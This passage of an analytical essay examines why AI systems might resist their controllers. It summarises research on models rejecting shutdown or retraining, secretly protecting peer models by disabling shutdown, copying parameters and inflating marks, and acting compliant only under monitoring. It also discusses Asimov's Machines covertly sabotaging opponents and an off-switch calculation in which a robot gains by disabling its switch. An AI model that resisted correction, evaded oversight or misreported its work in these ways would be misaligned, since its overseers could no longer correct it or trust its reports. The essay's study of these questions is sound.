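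The models tended to choose the short version more often when the job was tedious, even when both kinds of job required the same amount of text. The gap was wider in more capable models. In a second experiment, nearly every model preferred questions that invited abstract reflection, of the sort models write when left to themselves, over questions people had asked on Quora. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

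Wang and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to have trained for such preferences on purpose. A company that sells automation would want a model that sorts words willingly. They call these preferences "private" and compare them to those of individual people, which goes further than the evidence allows. They couldn't compare the models with versions that had only been through pretraining, so they don't know where the preferences came from. Some could be side effects of ordinary rewards, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the dislike of unwelcome truths is left over from training that once produced open flattery. They also reconstructed the questions about abstract matters from what models had already written, which could make those questions unusually easy for a model to continue.

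This isn't resistance, because the experimenters let the models choose the shorter list. But if a model mildly dislikes sorting, an order to sort ten thousand words would go against a preference that the company that trained it didn't intend it to have.

### Caused by training, intended by nobody

Dr Gall made Čapek's robots more irritable, and they came to want mastery over people. It was unclear whether this counted as a goal their makers had given them. The same question applies to the agent that learned to go right, because its training caused that goal but the people who ran the training intended a different one.

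Suppose parents take their daughter to the swimming pool every Saturday, hoping she will come to love swimming, and buy her chips afterwards. She comes to love the chips instead. When they switch to a pool without a café, she refuses to get in the car. The parents caused her to want chips, and they might have foreseen it. But if they want to predict whether she will make a scene, what matters is that she wants chips and they only want her to swim.

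The argument for docile machines needs the makers to have intended the agent's goals as well as caused them. Premise 2 holds that an agent revolts only over a goal its controller did not supply, and premise 3 that a designed agent has only the goals its makers gave it. If "supply" and "give" mean "cause", premise 3 is true, because training caused whatever goals the agent has. But premise 2 is then hard to believe, since there is no obvious reason for an agent to give way to its makers over a goal they produced by accident and don't share. If the words mean "cause intentionally", premise 2 is more plausible, but CoinRun shows that premise 3 can be false.

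Such a goal comes from training, but it can set an agent against its controller just as an independent goal can. The CoinRun agent was not rebelling, because it had been given no orders and, as a program that played one video game, had no representation of its designers. Its goal wasn't frustrated either, because it reached the end of the level, although the researchers didn't get the behavior they wanted. A conflict would need an agent that understood its situation and developers who had noticed the problem and tried to correct it.

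### How retraining differs from coercion

Developers usually correct a wrong goal by training the agent again. Of everything they do to AI, retraining is in some ways the most like what a master does to a captive, because it imposes a goal that conflicts with one the agent already has.

Captivity blocks a person's desires without changing them. Someone in chains still wants to go home. Retraining an AI tries to change the desire itself, so it is more like the conversion and schooling of the boys whom Ottoman officials took for the Janissaries. If retraining works completely, the agent has nothing left to be frustrated about, because it now wants what its developers want. Any motive to resist must come earlier, while the agent still has its old goal and can tell what is about to happen.

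A delivery robot might learn that its company will retrain it to collect scrap metal instead. If it wants parcels to arrive, it can work out that fewer will arrive once it no longer cares about them. Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right that rationality doesn't require the robot to preserve its goals, it could still object to the retraining for that reason alone.

Petersen thought it permissible to design a willing servant from scratch but wrong to rewrite an existing person. Bradley and Saad (2025) reply in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that developers of advanced AI can't stay within this limit. Nobody knows how to write in an agent's values at the start, so developers have to cultivate them over a long course of training, which will keep changing a mind that already exists.

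Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. When Emma makes a choice the company dislikes, the company erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. When she begins to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful brainwashing. They don't think the company can excuse it by training Emma to consent, because that training would have to begin before she had consented.

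In Bradley and Saad's example of an AI called Emma, installing values turns into replacing them at some point during her development. At first her thinking is so disordered that Bradley and Saad hesitate to credit her with any beliefs or desires, so adjusting her overrides nothing. By the end she has views of her own, and the same kind of adjustment overrides them. Developers of language models could pass a similar point without noticing, because they have no agreed way to tell when a model has begun to want something. Emma is a poor guide to whether a machine without human desires would resist, however, since her mind is modelled on human brains.

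Bradley and Saad also discuss Sun Probe, a thought experiment by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose designers made it long to dive into the Sun and send back data as it dissolves. It knows they gave it this longing and is delighted about it. The original case concerns whether building such a probe is wrong, but one can extend it so that, after a budget cut, the agency cancels the dive and plans to retrain the probe to enjoy photographing comets.

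The agency gave the probe its longing for the Sun and now plans to remove that longing. If the probe locked its hatches and fired its engines, it would be acting on the agency's former wishes. Retraining might well leave the probe happier than stranding it in orbit with its longing intact, but at present it wants to reach the Sun, not merely to be content.

### How old goals survive without a defence

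*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what happens when agents that can't defend their goals are retrained. Brown and Young trained simple agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained many of them on a different object. Afterwards they put each agent into mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs.

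The agents mostly behaved consistently in these new mazes, though their training gave them no reason to. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often. The scores also showed that agents kept some of the value they had learned to place on the first object's colour and shape, even when the second stage of training involved neither. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and valued the new object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

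Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training changes a few underlying values. Roughly, each training stage makes the smallest change that satisfies the new objective. A simplified version shows how this could produce all three effects. Suppose an agent scores an object by adding a value for its colour to a value for its shape, all values start at zero, and training continues until the goal object scores 10.

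| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After further training on a red diamond | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

In the second stage the red diamond starts with a score of 5, all of it for being red, and needs 5 more. The smallest change adds 2.5 to the value of red and 2.5 to the value of diamond. Nothing in the second stage involves crosses, so the value of a cross stays at 5. The agent now does what its trainers asked, but if it encountered both objects, it would score the old red cross at 12.5 and the new red diamond at 10.

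Real agents behave less neatly than this. In Brown and Young's experiments, shapes generally mattered more than colours, and training on one feature sometimes changed the value of another. But the agents were not defending red crosses, since they had no way to know that they were being retrained. The old goal survived because the new training did not select against it.

A model that returns to old behaviour after retraining may therefore not have resisted the retraining. It resists only if it behaves as it does because it expects the change and prefers to avoid it. An observer could find resistance and simple reversion as hard to tell apart as a revolt and Robot's Cramp, the supposed malfunction in Karel Čapek's play R.U.R.

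### What models say about having their values changed

Language models can at least represent a change to their own values, since people can describe one to them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and used the answers to estimate the utility each model assigned to each outcome. They then described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, so that a model that now preferred the fall in poverty would prefer the kayak.

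Mazeika and colleagues measured the severity of reversing a model's preference between outcomes *o*₁ and *o*₂ as |*U*(*o*₁) − *U*(*o*₂)|, so reversing a strong preference counts as more severe than reversing a weak one. If a model dislikes severe reversals more than mild ones, it is attached to its present values. Larger models showed more of this attachment. They find the trend concerning, but say it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

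At least some of this has an innocent explanation. A future in which a powerful AI would rather have a kayak than see poverty fall is worse, and a model can say so without any special concern for itself. Most people would give the same answer about their own government. Larger models may be better at seeing what such a change would lead to. The answers are also only statements. What an agent says it prefers can differ from what it does, which is why Wang and colleagues made models carry out the tasks they chose.

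Mazeika and colleagues then retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, so any attachment it had to its old values did not greatly hinder the retraining. But larger models were more strongly attached to their values.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, studied whether developers could unintentionally make a model object to change. They fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short exchanges about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Others learned that they were the running process, the family of related models, their goal, or their preferences. The exchanges also covered what would count as the end of whatever "I" referred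 to. Another AI system checked that none of the exchanges expressed or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

Hao and Ho then described a maintainer's proposal to end one of these things without affecting the model's work, and let the model approve or reject it. When the proposal would end the thing a version had learned to identify with, that version rejected it more often than the same model without this training did.

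| What "I" refers to | What the maintainer proposes | Increase in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Replace them and delete every copy | 45 |
| Running process | End it and let a new one take over | 52 |
| Model family | Retire the whole series | 27 |
| Goal | Replace it with another | 8 |
| Preferences | Replace them with others | 24 |

Rejections fell more often than they rose for things a version had not learned to identify with, so the training didn't make the models more resistant in general. Nor were the models trying to keep themselves running. When Hao and Ho proposed shutting a model down and handing its work to an identical copy, the versions that identified with their goal approved 95 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for models without the training, presumably because the copy would pursue the same goal.

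An agent may oppose retraining because it wants some outcome and expects to do less for it afterwards. Hao and Ho's goal versions, which had learned that they were their objective, whatever it might be, suggest another motive. Such a model could object to having its objective replaced without caring much about the particular outcome. This is closer to how people talk about their convictions, as something they would not be themselves without. But the goal versions showed the weakest effect in the table, and all the results come from a single round of training for each version.

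The results fit more than one explanation. The models didn't refuse every change, as one might expect if they were only acting out the familiar story of a machine that refuses to die. But they could still have been playing a character that the researchers had described to them. People usually treat the end of a self as bad, and a model trained on their writing could have inferred that the character would object.

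The prompts also matter a great deal, because in them the maintainer put a proposal to the model and let it decide. A model that rejected the proposal was using a power it had been offered, which is closer to the delivery robot's authorised refusal on the railway crossing than to rebellion. An instruction that the maintainer's decision was final might have produced quite different answers, as similar wording did in some of the shutdown experiments.

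In another scenario, the model had built its own successor and had to choose whose purposes the successor would serve. Models without the extra training chose a successor that followed the human operator 96 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the versions that identified with their goal. Those versions made the successor a continuation of themselves in 44 per cent of cases, and in the other 10 per cent they had it put the old model's orders ahead of the operator's. Hao and Ho describe the continuations as going against the operator's instruction. Doing this with a real successor would be much closer to rebellion than rejecting a proposal is. But these models chose from a short list in an imaginary situation, and none of them had tools or could act on its choice.

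### When holding on to a goal is desirable

Developers work hard to give models good goals and want those goals to last, although the same resistance to change is worrying when a goal is bad. They don't want a model to lose its concern for users' safety after training on a few hundred examples of something else, but this does happen. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken a model's safety training. This effect is separate from the broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on certain narrow examples.

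Suppose a bank trains an assistant to explain its loans honestly. If a thief copied the assistant and tried to retrain it to defraud people, almost everyone would be glad if the attempt failed. The thief didn't supply the honesty, so it is an independent goal relative to the thief, and premise 2 allows for resistance. Now suppose instead that new managers at the bank want the assistant to push expensive loans and hide the charges. The bank would be trying to remove honesty that it had supplied itself, but many people would still hope that the assistant kept it.

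An agent would hold on to a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. If the CoinRun agent could have understood and resisted retraining, it would have defended going right, because that was its goal. Seeing the coin wouldn't have shown it that the goal was mistaken. A developer who makes good values hard to remove also makes it harder to correct values that only looked good in training.

An agent that resisted only harmful changes would have to judge which changes were harmful, using the same values that might need correcting. For example, an assistant that had learned to value customers' approval when it should have valued honesty would regard honesty training as harmful whenever honest answers annoyed customers. So approving of the goal an agent defends in one case is little evidence that it is safe for the agent to be able to defend its goals, though this isn't a reason to make models give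 up everything on request.

### Whether a developer's goal can take the place of a captive's own

The bank's old managers wanted honest explanations, and the new ones don't. Calling the bank the source of the assistant's honesty hides that change. "The same developer" can be the same company and still want entirely different things from one year to the next.

A developer can be in conflict with a goal it caused even if it never changes its mind. The makers of the CoinRun agent always wanted it to collect the coin, yet they would have been in such a conflict if the agent had been able to resist them. So a goal that a developer causes can conflict with the developer's wishes in at least two ways. It may persist after those wishes change, or it may never have matched them.

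In both cases, the goal can play the same role as a captive's wish to go home. It exists before the controller interferes, and it can give the agent a reason to prevent the interference. The captive and the captor are in conflict because they want different things. This conflict is so likely because the captor didn't cause the captive's wish, but it would be possible even if he had.

A developer can also try to train an unwanted desire out of an AI, which captors could seldom do to their captives. This makes a successful revolt less likely if the training does what the developer thinks it does. But it also gives an agent that expects the retraining and still cares about its present goal more reason to resist beforehand, because afterward it will no longer want to.

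## Grievance learned from human writing

In most of the cases so far, an agent resisted because something blocked its goal. A language model might act like a rebel without having any such goal. It learned to write from text that includes stories of slaves revolting, workers striking and robots turning on their makers. If a model's situation resembles one of those stories, the model may continue the story.

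### Playing the part of a rebel

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop this idea in detail in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Developers turn a language model into a chatbot by preceding the conversation with a short script that describes a helpful assistant and usually includes sample dialogue. The model then writes what such a character would probably say.

As the conversation gets longer, it can outweigh the script and change the character the chatbot plays. Love triangles are common in fiction, so a user can steer a chatbot into the role of the rejected lover. Stories about computers that attack people to protect themselves are also common, and Shanahan and colleagues expect the right prompt to bring out that role in the same way. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably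 choose its own. It said it had a duty to serve its users, which is much the same reason Russell's coffee machine would have for protecting itself. On the role-play account, the model could have made the remark without fear or calculation. Most characters who say "I" in the training text are humans who want to stay alive, and the model wrote as they do.

A model doesn't commit to a part in advance, as an actor does. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to someone who plays twenty questions without ever picking an object. Each answer fits the earlier ones, but if the user asks the model to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object. In the same way, one opening could lead to a loyal assistant on one run and a resentful one on the next. Shanahan and colleagues therefore think that "it is role-play all the way down" and that the model has no true self for a threatening outburst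 to reveal.

They were writing about models that had only been pretrained, and they say it is unclear how well the account applies after further training. Some later behaviour fits it badly. For example, Gemini accepted shutdown every time once it had handed in its answers, which doesn't much resemble the behaviour of a fictional computer that is afraid to die.

### Changing the training text

If models learn rebellion from stories, models trained on different stories should behave differently. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, replacing about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. They trained the other two on the ordinary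 text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs face a high-stakes choice and behave badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it more than 4,000 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One was what its developers would want, and the other would help an AI with aims of its own, for example by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The table shows how often each model chose the second.

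| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Examples of good behaviour made by far the biggest difference, and the effect persisted after all four models had gone through the same further training. When both were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

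The evidence that stories of rebellion make models rebel is weaker. Extra examples of bad behaviour raised the rate of bad choices only from 45 to 51 per cent, and only in scenarios like those in the documents. Both rates are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. After further training, the model given these examples behaved better than the ordinary one, although Tice and colleagues found lasting harm in some versions trained on them late in pretraining. Filtering had a larger effect, but it removed news and research about AI as well as science fiction.

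Fiction may also have less influence than people fear. Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, but these helped far less than documents about particular high-stakes choices. They suggest this is partly because most of a novel is plot and scenery.

Tice and colleagues added or removed only text about AI or other non-human minds. They left slave narratives and histories of strikes in the training data, so their experiment can't show whether a model learns from such writing to resent bad treatment.

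### Agents with a bad job

In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026) looked for this kind of learned resentment. They told a model it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four aspects of the job.

| Aspect | Versions |
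|---|---|
| Workload | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds of revision because the manager keeps rejecting adequate work without saying what is wrong |
| Manager's tone | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Pay | Equal, unequal by performance, unequal by coin toss, or skewed towards a system that a human operates |
| Threat | None, or a warning that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

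This gives 32 combinations, averaging 115 sessions each. After the job, the model rated its agreement with political statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements concerned the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, trade unions, meritocracy and what companies owe AI.

Workload had the largest effect on the models' views. Models that had to keep redoing their work expressed less faith in the system, and their agreement rose most with the statement that society needs radical restructuring. When Hall and colleagues asked the models to write tweets and opinion pieces about their experience, the political words that most distinguished the overworked models' writing were "unionize" and "hierarchy."

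The shifts were small, at roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the scale. If that refers to the six points between 1 and 7, the average answer moved by 0.12 to 0.3 of a point. Hall and colleagues also report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. It was −0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is medium to large by convention. The effects were smaller for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A small shift can produce a sizeable *d* when a model's answers vary little from one session to the next. For example, a shift of 0.3 of a point gives a *d* of 0.6 if the standard deviation is half a point.

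After the heavy workload, Sonnet was also more supportive of redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly. The other two models showed none of these changes. Sonnet was initially the least progressive of the three, so it may have had more room to shift in that direction.

### What a theory of grievance would predict

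If the models had been reacting as the theory of relative deprivation describes, pay should have affected their attitudes a great deal, since a coin toss doesn't make anyone deserve less than a colleague. But Hall and colleagues found no big differences in attitude based on pay or on how the manager treated the models.

A simpler theory, based on frustrated goals, explains the results better. A language model has nothing to spend its credits on, so unequal pay takes nothing away from it. But its task was to write a summary that the manager would accept, and the manager kept preventing it from finishing. Of the four aspects of the job, only the heavy workload clearly blocked a goal the experimenters had given the model. However, rejecting good work without explanation is also unfair, so a defender of the grievance theory could say the models objected to the unfairness.

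Hall favours role-play as the explanation. In a *Wired* interview quoted by Futurism, he hypothesises that the repetitive rejections push a model into the persona of someone with a very unpleasant job. A reader who commented on the copy of the article in Imas's newsletter similarly thinks the models recognised the pattern of a frustrated worker with a bad manager, and completed it. The reader argues that human class consciousness depends on material interests and on needing a wage, and that the models have neither.

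But human writing is also full of complaints about unequal pay and rude bosses, and the models hardly reproduced those patterns. This may be because the rejections took up much of the conversation, while the news about pay came only at the end. To separate the theories, an experimenter could ask for the same number of revisions but give a good reason each time. That would keep the repetition and remove most of the unfairness.

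Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, show that a model can start talking like an extremist without being mistreated. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, play one of 3,309 characters based on respondents to an American survey. A second copy of the model spent 30 turns trying to make one of the character's beliefs more extreme. Compared with a neutral conversation on the same topic, this increased the character's stated support for violent protest and willingness to go to war. The effect was stronger for beliefs the character already considered important, but it also occurred with trivial beliefs, such as "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches".

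When an important belief became more extreme, related beliefs moved with it, while unimportant ones stayed comparatively stable, so the characters were not just choosing higher numbers on every question. This suggests that the attitudes a model adopts for a role can be connected to one another, as a person's are, without any frustrated goal behind them. But the second copy was deliberately pushing for extremism, whereas the job Hall and colleagues assigned had no political content.

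### Attitudes and actions

A model that agrees in a survey that society needs restructuring is completing an assigned task and hasn't disobeyed anyone. Hall and colleagues did not test whether overworked agents cut corners or sabotage their work, though they plan to. They also found clear signs in some of the models' writing that the models had recognized the setup as a study. A run of pointless rejections followed by a political questionnaire is quite a strong hint about what the experimenter might hope to see.

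Hall and colleagues tested whether the attitudes could spread in a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions. They asked each model to write a note for a future copy of itself, since agents often save notes for later sessions because they otherwise remember nothing. The notes rarely mentioned politics but nearly always described the working conditions. New copies that read a note from an overworked predecessor expressed less faith in the system, even though their own workload was light.

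One of these notes, written by Gemini 3 Pro, tells its reader to remember "the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways of being heard. If there are none, it advises the reader to "simply execute the task as given". The note expresses a grievance but recommends obedience, much like Scott's peasants, who complained among themselves but stayed deferential in public.

### Protecting another model

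Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, measured actions instead of attitudes. They gave a model a routine job at a fictional company, such as marking another model's work or managing files on a server. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The first model also learned from company files or its own stored memory whether this "peer" had been cooperative, uncooperative or somewhere in between when they worked together in the past.

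All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested sometimes protected the peer. They inflated its marks, disabled the shutdown, copied its parameters to another server, or followed instructions only when there were signs of monitoring. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's parameters in up to 97 per cent. Every model also protected uncooperative peers, but at lower rates. Most models protected themselves more when they had a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials with a peer and 1 per cent without one.

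Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly. It called shutting down the peer unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal first. Open refusal is closer to what Aha and Coman call non-compliance than to a secret rescue, because the people in charge know about it and can decide what to do next.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts never mentioned protecting a peer and didn't stress the importance of the assigned task. This makes the result hard to explain as an attempt to finish the task, the explanation that seems to work for models that resist their own shutdown. A model whose only goal was to finish marking would have no reason to save the one it was marking, because protecting the peer meant doing the assigned job badly.

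*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) describes an independent replication with five of the models. The models again protected peers, and in most scenarios they protected friendlier peers more. The exact rates are less certain. Rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published figures by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different results when it ran that model again.

The replication also included a comparison in which a human employee who would lose their job took the peer's place. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they protected an AI, so they gave no sign of favoring other AIs.

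### Rival explanations

Song says her team doesn't know why the models do this. According to Kahn, the paper's possible explanations include role-play, patterns from the training data, too broad an idea of harm, and perhaps a genuine motive to preserve others. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) explains how two of these might work. Models may have absorbed human instincts about loyalty from human writing, or they may have learned from safety training, which forbids causing harm, that deleting a working AI is harmful.

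Some outside critics have another explanation: they think the design of the experiment shaped the result, and that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation, according to an Axios report cited in *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays a loyal colleague | Friendlier peers get more protection, and humans get it too | Uncooperative peers also get some |
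| Safety training taught too broad an idea of harm | Claude Haiku 4.5 calls the shutdown harmful | It doesn't explain why a friendly history matters, or why other models act in secret |
| The model responds to an obvious test | The company and its documents are fictional | Gemini 3.1 Pro also copied parameters in agent software that businesses use, though the scenario was still invented |
| The model really wants to preserve the peer | It acts against its instructions | The other explanations predict the same behaviour |

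The first two could both be true, since a model might play a loyal colleague who also thinks deletion is harmful. In the replication, a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, showed these behaviours at about the same overall rate across three successive stages of later training, though it copied parameters less and pretended to comply more. This is slight evidence that the last stages didn't create the tendency. It doesn't show that pretraining did, because the model could not use the necessary tools before the first of those stages.

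Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the misbehaviour of at least one model, Kimi K2.5. Another AI system classified the model's written reasoning when it misbehaved, and found that 99 per cent of the time the reasoning noted the conflict with the model's instructions and gave a reason for going ahead.

Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the group behind the study, calls "peer-preservation" a label for observed behaviour and doesn't claim that the models had genuine intent. It also says that models can develop goals of their own. These statements are compatible if a goal is whatever best explains a pattern of competent behaviour, as it was for the agent that ran past the coin. In that sense, the models had the goal of protecting the peer. The user hadn't supplied this goal, and the developers had presumably caused it without intending to.

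### Whether a performance can be a rebellion

Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone who has lost money to a deceptive chatbot will not be consoled to hear that it was only playing a role. A model with access to email or a bank account can do as much damage playing a role as it could acting sincerely. But harmful behavior is rebellion only if it is purposeful, so it matters whether a model that is only imitating a character can have a purpose.

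Suppose the delivery robot is controlled by a language model that was trained on a great deal of writing about strikes. The dispatcher sends the robot back five times without saying what was wrong, and it parks and announces that it is on strike. If it gives up as soon as somebody blocks its parking space, it was probably just repeating what strikers say. If it finds another space, disables its receiver and reports a false location, it is adjusting its actions to stay on strike. It then has a purpose, even though it learned that purpose from text, as many human strikers learned theirs from pamphlets and songs.

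Shanahan and colleagues would say that the goal belongs to the character, not the model. They concede, though, that the difference between acting for oneself and playing at it starts to look "a little moot" once the role-play affects the world. The character controls the robot for as long as the strike lasts, so the dispatcher has to deal with the character.

A strike like this would be a problem for the premise that agents revolt only when a controller frustrates one of their goals. The robot had a goal of delivering parcels, but striking doesn't advance that goal. It acquired the wish to strike along with the role, only after the dispatcher's messages arrived. An agent that starts wanting to defy orders when it hears one seemed like an odd exception when the only examples were imaginary, but it might be fairly ordinary for a language model. One could save the premise by counting the robot's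 readiness to take offence as an earlier goal, but then almost any disposition would count as a goal.

Nobody has yet shown a clear case of an AI rebelling over a grievance of its own that it learned from human writing. Hall's overworked models only stated opinions, and Potter's models disobeyed for someone else's sake.

### How far the human comparison returns

LeCun and Zador argued that machines have no survival instinct because they did not evolve. Language models did not evolve either, but they learned from the writing of people, who did. They can reproduce what people say out of fear of death, and perhaps some of what people do, without being afraid. This argument is therefore less reassuring about language models than about chess programs.

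The comparison with human revolt applies only partly here. People decide whether to revolt based on what they want and their chances of success, whereas a model's imitation of revolt depends on how closely its situation resembles something in the text it learned from. A model could rebel when it has nothing to gain, or quietly accept treatment that would infuriate a person, as Hall's models largely did when a coin toss decided their pay.

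Written records are also a distorted guide to how people behave. Most subordinates obey most of the time, but writers rarely describe routine obedience, so a model that learned about rebellion from novels and histories would probably overestimate how often it happens. Yet the same training text also contains loyal servants and millions of pages of people politely answering questions, and developers then train models heavily towards that sort of character.

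Even if a model's complaints come from a role it is playing, removing their apparent cause may be the simplest way to stop them. A manager who explained each rejection would help a model that was frustrated because it couldn't finish its summary, and would also make the job less like stories in which workers turn against their bosses. A company could therefore try this without first deciding whether the grievance was real.

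## Whether a desire to defer leaves anything to rebel over

The argument for docile machines is strongest when an AI has exactly the desires its designers meant to give it, rather than a wrong goal learned from training or a grievance learned from human writing. Even then, whether it could resist its controllers depends on which desires the designers chose.

### Three desires a designer could choose

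Suppose a family buys a robot to look after a grandmother who lives alone. Every evening it cooks her dinner and gives her a heart pill. Its makers could have designed it to want to do these jobs, to want whatever is good for her, or to want to do as she says and accept correction.

Suppose a robot brings a woman her evening pill and she tells it to put the pill away. If the robot only wants to do its jobs, the order blocks what it wants, just as shutdown would block a machine that wants to fetch coffee. If it wants what is good for her, its response depends on why it thinks she gave the order. If it thinks she may know that her doctor has changed the prescription, it has no reason to object. But if it is sure that she is confused, it has a reason to crush the pill into her yoghurt. A robot that wants to defer to her puts the pill away, perhaps after telling her it thinks she is making a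 mistake.

Deference here means a disposition to accept correction, interruption and shutdown by someone with the authority to order them. Unlike the other two desires, it doesn't give the robot a result to protect from the person giving the orders. The robot can still face conflicting orders when several people have authority. If the daughter who pays for the robot has told it never to let her mother miss a pill, and the mother tells it to let her skip one, it will disobey one of them whatever it does. The designers have to decide whose order takes priority, and the person who is overruled may well feel that the robot has rebelled.

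A desire to obey can also backfire if the designers treat obedience as a quantity to increase. A robot that wanted to carry out as many orders as possible would have the same reason as the coffee machine to avoid being switched off. It might also pester the grandmother for easy orders. The designers need something narrower, a robot that follows the orders it is given without trying to influence which ones it gets.

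### Benevolent machines that stop listening

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is about machines that want what is good for people. The First of Asimov's three laws forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second makes it obey people unless an order conflicts with the First. By 2052, four computers called the Machines manage the world's economy, one for each region, and they have started to make small errors. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, finds that the errors have hurt people and companies linked to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects that the Society's members are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit the Machines, and he wants to suppress the Society.

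Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, explains that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. They have worked out that humanity needs them for its peace and prosperity, so they do a little harm to the few people who might get rid of them. In effect, they have extended the First Law from individual humans to humanity. They keep this secret because people would be angry and resist.

The Machines in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" have no grievance. They want to stay in charge only because they think people will be better off, and that motive comes from a rule their makers wrote. Nobody has ordered them to step down, but they are covertly making sure that nobody can, which is purposeful resistance to human authority. The Second Law, which requires robots to obey people, doesn't restrain them, because it gives way whenever obedience would cause harm, and the Machines judge what causes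 harm. Susan Calvin, a robopsychologist, thinks humanity never controlled its own future and that the Machines will look after it well. She may be right, but Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, can hardly check while the Machines hide what they are doing.

### The off-switch game

A machine might instead defer because it wants to help but isn't sure what would help. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what she values. The robot can take an action immediately without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

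Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If it asks her and she always judges rightly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot therefore does better by asking the human. Being switched off doesn't frustrate its goal, because she would switch it off only if its action would have hurt her, and the robot doesn't want to hurt her.

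Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person always chooses what is best for her, asking is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, however confident it is that the action is good. Writing *U* for the action's value to her, the robot's incentive to ask is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

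The first quantity is what the robot would lose by switching itself off instead of asking, and the second is what it would lose by acting at once. In the example they are 9 and 2, so the incentive is 2.

The result depends on her decision giving the robot information about whether the action is good. Lightning might disable the robot, but it would give no such information, so the robot gains nothing by exposing itself to lightning.

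It also depends on her judgement. Suppose she judges wrongly 30 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is now worth

0.9 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.3 × (−20) = 5.7

Acting without asking is worth 7, while asking is worth 9 − 11ε, where ε is the error rate. When ε exceeds 2/11, or about 18 per cent, acting is better, so a robot that wants only to help the human has a reason to disable its own off switch.

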